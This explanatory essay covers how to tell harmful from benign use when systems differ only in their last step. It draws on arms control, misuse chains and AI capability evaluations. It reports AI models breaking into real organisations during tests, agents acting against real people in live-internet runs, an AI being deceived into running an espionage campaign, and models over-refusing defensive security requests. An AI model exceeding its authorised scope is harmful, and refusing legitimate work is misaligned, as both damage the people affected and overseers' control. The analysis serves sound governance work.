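# Telling Dangerous Systems from Benign Ones When Only the Last Step Differs

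## What it means for two systems to differ only in the last step

Almost every tool is dual-use to some degree, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. This usually causes little trouble, because the harmful version looks different or takes visible work to build. The harder cases are systems that are identical for harmless and harmful users until the final action. Testing what such a system can do gives the same result for both, so a regulator, vendor or buyer who wants to prevent the harmful use without losing the ordinary one needs another way to tell the two uses apart.

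A drone that sprays crops and a drone that drops a munition can have identical range, lifting power and accuracy. Each takes off with a load, flies to a set of coordinates and holds its height. The crop sprayer then opens a valve, while the other drone opens a release hook.

Protein-design software proposes chains of amino acids likely to fold into a chosen shape or bind a chosen molecule. One scientist could use it to design part of a vaccine and another to design a toxin. In both cases the output is a string of letters in a file, which harms nobody until somebody makes the protein, usually from DNA that encodes it.

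The last pair comes from software. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Its owner tells it to test her own server, and it scans for open services, finds an outdated program and runs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Running the same commands on a stranger's server would be a break-in. The two cases differ in who owns the server and whether the owner agreed, and neither fact appears in the commands.

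A system's capability profile is everything tests can measure about what it can do. The last step, or actuation step, is the action by which its output changes the world, such as a release, a synthesis run or a command sent to a live server. Two systems differ only in the last step when their capability profiles match and the harm depends on that action. The match is rarely perfect. One drone may have a tank and nozzles for spraying where the other has a hook, and an expert may well be able to tell two protein sequences apart by reading them. But a test before sale would miss both differences, because a user can swap a tank for a hook after buying the drone, and a protein sequence doesn't exist until somebody designs it.

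### Two earlier attempts: atomic energy and chemicals

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

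The consultants rejected the first plan they considered, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise, because peaceful and military atomic work were, for much of their course, "interchangeable and interdependent". An inspector would find the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors in either kind of programme, and would have to work out what the operators meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. They doubted that good scientists would take such a job, or that any country would tolerate the inspections for long. They also expected a force that only policed to fall behind the technology, because inspectors can't search for a factory if they don't know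 the principle it works on.

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that made purpose irrelevant. An international authority would own all uranium mining, all enrichment and all plutonium production. Anyone else who opened a mine would break the rule by that act alone, whatever they said the ore was for. This required a large sacrifice from every nation, which would lose the right to run a whole stage of the industry. The plan also depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues conceded that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Drones, protein-design tools and AI agents are closer to that harder case, because they require no scarce ingredient whose possession alone would identify a harmful user.

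The consultants outlined lighter measures for activities they judged safe. Nations could run certain reactors under licence, with a little inspection, on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium 235 or plutonium treated to make it unsuitable for explosives but still able to produce power. They estimated that turning fuel diverted from one such reactor into a small number of weapons might take two or three years. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would shift as the technology changed. The plan never came into force. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen to present it to the United Nations, amended its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the amended version, according to the Nuclear Museum's note on Acheson's covering letter (1946).

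The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, includes purpose in its definition of a chemical weapon. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Under this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is prohibited unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

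Under the rule, chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it to hurt people, even though it appears on none of the treaty's three schedules, the lists that decide which chemicals companies must declare and inspectors may check. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explained this during the investigation of the April 2018 attack on Douma in Syria. The world produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, which The Trench considers impossible to inspect.

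Since nobody can inspect an intention, the drafters added a measurable condition. The exemption holds only while the "types and quantities" of a chemical fit the stated purpose. A laboratory with a few grams of a toxin can plausibly be doing research, but one with a tonne would need to justify the amount. This test works when harm takes more material than ordinary use does, so it helps little with chlorine or the crop-spraying drone, whose usual load might be enough to hurt a crowd. The drone's equipment is also hard to classify. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* counts spray tanks as weapons if someone designed them specifically to spread toxic chemicals for harm, and adds that a herbicide deliberately used to injure people could qualify too. An ordinary farm tank probably wouldn't meet the design test, so the case would depend on the chemical, and therefore on what the pilot intended.

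### Distinguishability and integration

Some dual-use problems are much harder than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace much of this difference to two properties of a technology and ask how each affects the chances of an arms control agreement.

Distinguishability is the ease with which an observer can tell military from civilian activity or, in the wider sense needed here, harmful from harmless use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian development paths overlap, how users deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can be converted into a military one. A battleship is easy to identify as military by its armour and heavy guns, but an enrichment plant's purpose is much harder to determine. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more a monitor needs to know and the closer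 the monitor has to get. For example, analysts can count missile silos from satellite images, but only somebody inside an enrichment plant can tell where the uranium goes.

Integration measures how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated the technology, the more inspectors learn by accident. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones. Inspectors have to enter civilian factories to check that none are secretly making them. There they see the production base for all the host's military drones, which is useful for choosing targets in a war, and the design of its commercial power systems, which is useful to a competitor. Inspecting a niche industry reveals much less. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they didn't raise concerns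 about the rest of the country's defences.

Low distinguishability makes intrusive inspection necessary, while high integration makes it more likely to expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Their main example is the failed attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons, where dangerous and benign systems could differ only in the last step. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but they could not find a way for the Soviets to verify this. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that the necessary inspections would disclose too much.

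Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to the computing clusters that train AI models. Just as the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, the same cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. A monitor who checks the size of a training run could also learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Daley therefore proposes a requirement called "filterability", under which the monitoring channel should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitor collected and kept. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can build such a channel against a hostile state.

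To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 weapon technologies and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They split some technologies into separate periods because their properties changed, which gave 29 episodes. They coded each episode high or low on distinguishability and on military and civilian integration, and compared the codes with what negotiators achieved. The rows below cover the fields of the three pairs, with the nuclear and chemical cases for comparison.

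| Technology and period | Distinguishability | Integration (military / civilian) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Low | Low / low | Agreement with intrusive inspection |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | Low | Low / high | Agreement with intrusive inspection |
| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Low | Low / high | Agreement without verification |
| Cyber, 1969–2020 | Low | High / high | Proposals, no agreement |
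| Drones, 1982–2006 | High | High / low | Export limits, no inspections |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | Low | High / high | Proposals, no new agreement |

Cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology all fall in the dead zone. For cyber weapons, the Vaynman and Volpe appendix cites Nmap, a free network scanner that attackers and defenders both use to find weak points. Drones changed category in 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial licence for one. That year, federal agencies also converted the Predator, an armed military drone, for disaster relief and domestic surveillance by removing its weapons and advanced sensors. In biotechnology, research on a disease and research on a weapon use similar methods and equipment, although turning a pathogen into a working weapon and delivering it remains hard. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but included no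 means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that other states struggled to detect.

As coded, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. That result is suspiciously good. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical codes in the table, yet Vaynman and Volpe place only biotechnology in the dead zone. They separate the two by judging whether military or commercial worries weighed more in the negotiations, and they already knew how the negotiations had ended. The data set is therefore better read as an orderly comparison of past cases than as a record of successful predictions. It also concerns states, which can refuse inspectors, whereas a company can make inspection a condition of sale. Disclosure is still a risk for the customer, because a bank that lets a vendor read everything an AI agent did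 on its network also reveals details of the network itself.

The codes are not permanent either. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. These choices by designers and operators, which no treaty required, made the two uses easier to tell apart. US negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed.

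### Three kinds of control

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, including AI, states do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. They admit that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. The choice is less stark for a single system, because somebody can check the action itself, the person who takes it or the record it leaves.

An actuator-level control, placed in or around the last step, blocks the action or requires authorization for it. For example, a drone's release mechanism might stay locked unless the aircraft is over a field that its owner has registered. Deployment-context licensing grants permission to a named user for a stated purpose and setting, rather than to the system itself. A regulator might allow a security firm to run an AI agent only against the servers of clients who have agreed in writing. End-use monitoring means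 checking how people use a system after its release or sale, as when the supplier of a protein-design tool reviews what its customers have designed with it.

These controls rely on different facts. The lock on the drone detects position, so it would stop a release over a city but permit one over a registered field full of farm workers. A licence depends on who the user is and what they have promised, and the licensing office does not see the agent's commands as they are sent. A supplier who reads the design records sees what users did, but perhaps weeks later, and only if they worked on a system that keeps records. Capability tests, and export rules that list items by technical specification, start from the capability profile, which is the same for both uses. A control can therefore distinguish the harmful use from the harmless one only if the facts it relies on differ between them.

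## Finding the step where harmful and harmless use part

An analyst needs to know where the harmful and harmless uses diverge before choosing a control. One way to find out is to list the steps of each use in order, from a person's intention to the effect on the world, and cross out every step that appears in both. The remaining steps are the candidates for a control.

Buying, flying and hovering are the same for the crop-spraying drone and the armed one. They differ in the operator's intention, the load, the destination and the release. The last three are physical facts that somebody might be able to check.

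A scenario in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) shows the drawback of putting a control on a step that harmful and harmless uses share. A user asks an AI system to help increase the range and payload of a custom drone, which he says will carry medical supplies to remote villages after disasters. An attacker might want the same improvements. The system could help fully, or it could steer the design towards reliability and weather resistance instead. If it steers the design, an honest relief worker gets a less capable drone than he wanted, while an attacker can still find the engineering in a university textbook.

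Security researchers already map attacks in this way. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) breaks representative cyberattacks into phases and looks for bottlenecks, the phases that take an attacker the most time, effort or knowledge. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) maps the life cycle of a crime to find where AI could help, then tests each stage with its own questions. Both start from the attacker's chain, which is enough to find where AI help would matter most. But a bottleneck for attackers can also be a step that many honest people take. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, is hard for both a criminal and a hired tester, so the harmless chain has to be written out too.

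### Choosing among the steps that remain

Several steps usually survive, and five questions help to choose among them.

- **Who holds the step, meaning who is able to stop it?** A lock on a release hook is in the hands of the drone's owner, who may be the attacker and can unscrew it. A DNA supplier is a separate company that can refuse an order.
- **What can an outsider observe?** This is distinguishability again, applied to a single step.
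- **How many legitimate users pass through it?** If a million honest people take the step for every attacker, nearly all false alarms and delays will fall on honest people.
- **Can anyone undo it?** If not, the control has to act beforehand.
- **How long before the harm does it come?** A reviewer who reads the logs every Monday can't stop something that takes seconds.

The table applies these questions to the last step in each of the three running pairs.

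| | Spraying drone | Protein-design tool | AI agent testing a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared steps, struck out | Buying the drone, flying to coordinates, hovering | Installing the software, running a design, ranking the results | Scanning for services, finding an outdated program, choosing an exploit |
| Steps that remain | Load, destination, release | Purpose of the protein, DNA synthesis, production, use | Choice of server, owner's consent, sending the exploit |
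| Last step examined | Release | DNA synthesis | Exploit sent to a live server |
| Who holds it | The pilot, and the manufacturer if it built in a lock | A DNA supplier, or the laboratory if it owns a synthesizer | Whoever runs the agent, and the network that carries its traffic |
| What an outsider can observe | The place and time, rarely the contents | For an order, the sequence and the customer's name | The target's address and some traffic, rarely the owner's consent |
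| Legitimate users passing through | Every farmer who sprays by drone | Every laboratory that needs new DNA | Security testers and firms checking their own systems |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Yes, until somebody uses the product | Partly: the owner can close the hole but can't recall copied data |
| Time before harm | Seconds | Days or longer | Seconds to weeks |

The DNA order is the easiest of these to control. An outside company handles the order, can read the sequence and has time to question the customer. The drone's release is much harder to control, because there are only seconds to act and the person operating it may be the attacker. A control on the destination would have more time to work, since the flight software has the coordinates for the whole journey.

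In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which a model broke into the live systems of a real organisation. In each, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant breaking into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Almost the only difference between the exercise and a real break-in was who owned the target. According to Defense One (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside evaluator had left the models connected to the internet. Their instructions said they had no internet access, so they treated every machine they could reach as part of the exercise.

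Nobody intended a break-in, and the task would have been harmless on the machines the evaluators meant to use. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organisations told Anthropic they hadn't detected the activity, even though the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. So an analyst who enters "the target will notice" in the table should check that it's true.

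Who controls a step matters just as much here. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes three independent ways to stop a hacking agent: kill its process, shut down the machine it runs on, or cut that machine's network connection. These are good safeguards when the operator is honest, but a criminal running the agent on his own machine would control the first two and probably wouldn't use them.

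### The Misuse Chain and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, set out a coarser chain that is useful for comparing controls at different stages. In their Misuse Chain, someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse and carries it out, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. An intervention can change the capabilities, reduce the harm or improve the response. With a fraudulent email, for example, an AI company could refuse to write it, a mail provider could filter it out, and the police could prosecute the sender.

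Their capability stage includes a system's capability profile and everything else the attacker needs, such as chemical ingredients or convincing social media accounts. A commercial drone's geofence is a virtual boundary that makes the drone stop and hover, so they count it as a restriction on capabilities, even though it acts close to the last step.

Nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also hinders legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They assess it by multiplying two ratios:

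Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product equals the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a higher product makes a stronger case for the intervention. The intervention breaks even at 1, before counting the cost of running it. Their verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio inverts the ratio, but the formula fits their argument.

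*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured one of these quantities, the share of legitimate uses wrongly caught, for AI models that refuse requests about hacking. It collected 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned competition. Three models released in 2024 refused or gave only vague help with 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack. Defenders have to use words such as "exploit" and "payload", and the models refused 30.5% of requests containing such words, compared with 11.2% of the rest.

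Models refused more of the requests that mentioned authorisation (21.8%) than of those that didn't (11.6%). Some of that gap could come from the kinds of task in which students mentioned it, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the mentions from refused requests, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse such requests because attackers also claim to be authorised. Newer models may do better, but attackers and legitimate users can still both type a claim of permission.

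Suppose an AI company has 10,000 users who ask for help with hacking, and 10 of them are criminals. Each criminal does as much harm as 500 legitimate users do good. The Value Ratio is (10 ÷ 9,990) × 500, or about 0.5. A filter stops 8 of the 10 criminals and wrongly stops 12.2% of the legitimate users, the rate Campbell and colleagues found. If stopping a user prevents all the harm or good they would do, the Targetedness Ratio is 80 ÷ 12.2, or about 6.6, and the product of the two ratios is about 3.3. The filter prevents 4,000 units of harm and about 1,220 units of benefit.

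Now suppose that 7 of the 8 blocked criminals get the same help from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer. The filter works as well as before and does the same damage, but it now prevents only 500 units of harm. The product falls to about 0.4, which means the filter does more damage than good.

### When to restrict capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell concede that controls late in the chain are usually better targeted. A criminal and a security professional can ask a model the same question about how to break into a network, so the question alone doesn't distinguish them, but an investigator can look at what each did with the answer. They argue that restricting capabilities makes sense when interventions at other stages are not effective enough, the potential harm is large, and somebody can design a restriction that leaves most legitimate use alone.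 They think the case for restrictions will grow stronger as AI misuse becomes more harmful and harder to defend against, and as the restrictions become more precise.

Anderljung and Hazell apply this to AI tools that predict whether a molecule is toxic. Chemical weapons can do severe harm, there are too many possible targets to protect them all, and punishing an attacker afterwards comes too late for the victims. They therefore propose that developers keep such tools on their own servers, block results above a set level of toxicity, and log what each user generates. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for an exemption. A determined group could still train its own model, but fewer people could do that. They add that measures outside AI, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, probably matter even more.

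The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They want governments to focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. They note that AI has no physical bottleneck, as nuclear weapons do in uranium, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government trying to contain those capabilities would have to license model releases and restrict open-weight models, which would mostly burden people who had done nothing wrong. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could still defeat the effort.

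Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools, which anyone could download, have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Defenders used these tools to fix their own programs, and had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing. In biology, an attacker with a dangerous design still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Controls on those later steps also work against attackers who never used AI. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a similar argument about hacking. He expects serious attackers to avoid closed models because the developer can watch them. He would make the best models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

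The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities only when later measures fall short, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Both want companies to screen orders for dangerous materials, though Anderljung and Hazell classify this as a capability restriction and Kapoor and Narayanan as a downstream defence.

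Their real disagreement is about how much a restriction on AI models achieves before the capability spreads, and whether later defences will be ready. In the example above, the filter's score fell to 0.4 because most criminals went elsewhere. If each crime did ten times as much harm, the score would rise to about 4 and the filter would be worth having again, even though it stopped only one criminal in ten. This is the best argument for limiting capabilities that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. The argument fails if everyone can go elsewhere, because then the restriction prevents no harm.

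The case for intervening downstream is more convincing for biology than for hacking. In biology, people other than the attacker control several of the later steps, including the supply of DNA. When an AI agent attacks a hospital, the later step takes place on the hospital's own server, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list hospitals, schools and power grids among the systems with too little protection. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

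In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's plan to restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses, and to use AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. They are wary of removing a capability altogether, because this might damage too many beneficial uses. The five current practices in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) are filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. All of them act on a developer's own model or on access to it, so they do not stop an attacker who uses someone else's model.

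### When the uses part earlier

If an analyst describes the early steps too loosely, harmful and harmless use can easily seem to part later than they do. For example, "the user runs the software" looks like a shared step, but the two uses may already differ in what the user told the software to look for.

The best-known example comes from a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, including Sean Ekins, who reproduces it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company whose software proposes new molecules as possible medicines. The software normally penalises molecules for predicted toxicity. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak about how others might misuse such technology, so the researchers reversed that part of the objective to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the model generated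 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily a user can redirect the search, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, but not whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. The ease of redirection is the important part for an analyst mapping the chain, because the medical and harmful searches diverged when the researchers set the objective, long before anyone could have ordered a chemical.

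How well a control works at this step depends on who runs the software. The company can check the objective if users have to send requests to its server, but nobody else can check it if users run their own copy. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that Urbina and colleagues recommended server access of this kind, along with a hotline for reporting anyone who develops toxic molecules for non-therapeutic purposes. But their own software resembled open-source programs that were already easy to get.

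The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, doubts that a control at that step would prevent much harm. He agrees that anyone in the field could reverse the objective, but says that difficulty finding toxic molecules doesn't hold weapon makers back. The models can't reliably predict whether a molecule is practical to manufacture, a weapon needs properties besides toxicity, and existing agents are already lethal enough. He concludes that regulation would hamper medical research without making anyone safer. His argument is a useful check on this procedure, since the step where harmful and harmless use diverge may contribute very little to the harm.

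Harmful and harmless uses of biology models can diverge even earlier, when a developer decides what to build and which data to use. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, note that many of these models are built for a single purpose known from the start. EVEScape, for example, was designed to predict which viral mutations will escape the immune system. Training data matters too, because models trained without viral sequences do worse at tasks involving viruses.

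Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing risks and benefits before development begins whenever a model is likely to have a dangerous capability or will learn from sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers can't predict who will eventually use the model, and a tool that forecasts viral mutations could be valuable to vaccine designers. But the review can influence how the developer releases the model, a decision that is final for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies. Few developers add protection later, and Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biology models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

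With AI agents, the early clue may be the list of targets. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group passed itself off to Claude as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A real testing firm might have clients this varied, but it should be able to produce a signed agreement from each, and somebody could have asked for those agreements before Claude sent the first exploit.

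### When there is no separate last step

The procedure assumes that a system produces something harmless, such as a design or a plan, which becomes dangerous when somebody acts on it. But sometimes the output itself is the harm, as when a hospital's AI agent tells a stranger a patient's diagnosis. The same answer to the same question could be legitimate if a doctor had asked. There is no later action to block, so any control has to check who is asking before the agent replies.

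According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, some people argue that certain outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers should deal with them while building the model. The argument is strongest when the output has almost no legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in photographs. The argument is much weaker for ordinary text, such as the example in *AI safety is not a model property* of a persuasive email that could be either marketing or phishing. There the harm depends on who sends the email and what happens to the person who replies, so mail filters and banks still have a chance to prevent it.

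Instructions for making a weapon fall between these cases. Somebody still has to follow them, but whoever publishes them can't control those later steps or take the information back. Urbina and colleagues faced this problem with their own paper. They withheld details of the method and had the Swiss laboratory review the text before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. In his slides, Ekins credits publication with drawing more attention to dual use, and then asks whether the paper should have been published at all.

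Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The first draft would have treated a chemistry teacher like a bomber's accomplice, while the final law distinguished them by what they knew. A prosecutor can try to prove that knowledge in court, but a text filter can't detect it.

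## What a capability evaluation can and cannot tell you

A capability evaluation tests what a model or machine can do, and developers or governments usually run it before release. A drone maker might measure how much weight its aircraft can lift, and an AI company might give an agent a practice network and count the machines it breaks into. The results help with several decisions, but they can't identify harmful users if harmful and harmless use require the same abilities.

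### The likelihood ratio

The base rate is the share of all users or orders that are harmful before anybody checks them. Suppose it is 1 in 100,000 for drone owners, and an observer then learns something new about one owner. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that this owner's use is harmful. The vertical bar means "given":

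P(harmful | evidence) = P(evidence | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(evidence)

The same formula holds with "harmless" in place of "harmful". Dividing the harmful version by the harmless one removes P(evidence), which is hard to estimate, and leaves:

P(harmful | evidence) ÷ P(harmless | evidence) = [P(harmful) ÷ P(harmless)] × [P(evidence | harmful) ÷ P(evidence | harmless)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of harmful use given the evidence. The right side multiplies the prior odds, which come from the base rate, by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the use is harmful than if it is harmless.

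Suppose the owner's drone passed a test of lifting 10 kilograms and hovering within a metre of a target. If spraying and dropping a munition both require this, every owner equipped for either job has a drone that passes. The probability of a pass is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of harmful use stays at 1 in 100,000. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because it would only measure more precisely an ability that both kinds of owner have. Test scores can't distinguish between users of the same released AI model either, because the scores are the same for all of them.

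Suppose the flight software reports that the owner tried to release a load outside the registered field. If half of all harmful owners would do this, and one harmless owner in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500. The odds that the owner is harmful rise to 500 to 99,999, or about 1 to 200. Among a million owners, 5 of the 10 harmful ones would set off the alarm, along with about 1,000 farmers, which is about 200 farmers for every attacker. These odds justify holding the release while someone phones the owner, but they are far too low to justify an arrest.

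Another observation with a ratio of 500 would raise the odds to about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two observations are independent among harmful owners and also among harmless ones. Two alarms caused by the same faulty satellite receiver, for example, provide little more evidence than one.

The ratio for a test score can differ from 1 if the harmful use needs more ability than the harmless one. For example, a drone that lifts only 10 kilograms cannot carry a 30-kilogram munition. Attackers might also prefer different products. If they bought heavy-lift drones twice as often as farmers, the purchase would have a ratio of 2 and would raise the probability to 1 in 50,000. But that evidence comes from the buyer's choice, and testing the drone afterwards would add nothing.

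### Showing that a system cannot yet reach the last step

A system that can't complete the steps leading to harm is safe with any user, so failing a test of those steps could in principle show that a system is safe. But a system can also fail because the test was weak. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound. They cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

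The odds formula shows how much a model's failure on a test should change an evaluator's estimate of its ability. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't carry out an attack, and the test would miss the ability in half of the models that have it. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability falls from one half to one third. If the test missed only one capable model in twenty, the probability would fall to about 5%.

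In hacking, even a sound negative result can go out of date within weeks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network that an agent must attack without human help). The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure gave little information about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

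By May a newer version of the same model had solved both ranges, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend too.

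The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The designers had left a weak route for the models to find in earlier ranges, but they left none in this one. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

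| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
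| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could escape detection on a live network. But evaluators have good reason to keep such tests away from real targets. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs with live internet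 access.

Zero Energy is strong evidence that these models can break into a well-built network, but it gives no evidence about whether attackers or hired testers will ask them to, since both need the same skills.

### Triggering safeguards

A developer can decide that a model needs safeguards without knowing who will misuse it. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, for instance, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The definition mentions neither the user nor the purpose. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI has to add safeguards before releasing a model that reaches this threshold.

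OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra when early tests left it unable to rule out the Critical level. This sensibly places the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks a capability, since a failed test is such weak evidence of inability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which models searched for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. A developer who waited for an Elite success before adding safeguards would have released GPT-6 Astra without the extra protection, and that model later solved Zero Energy.

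### Measuring how much help a system adds

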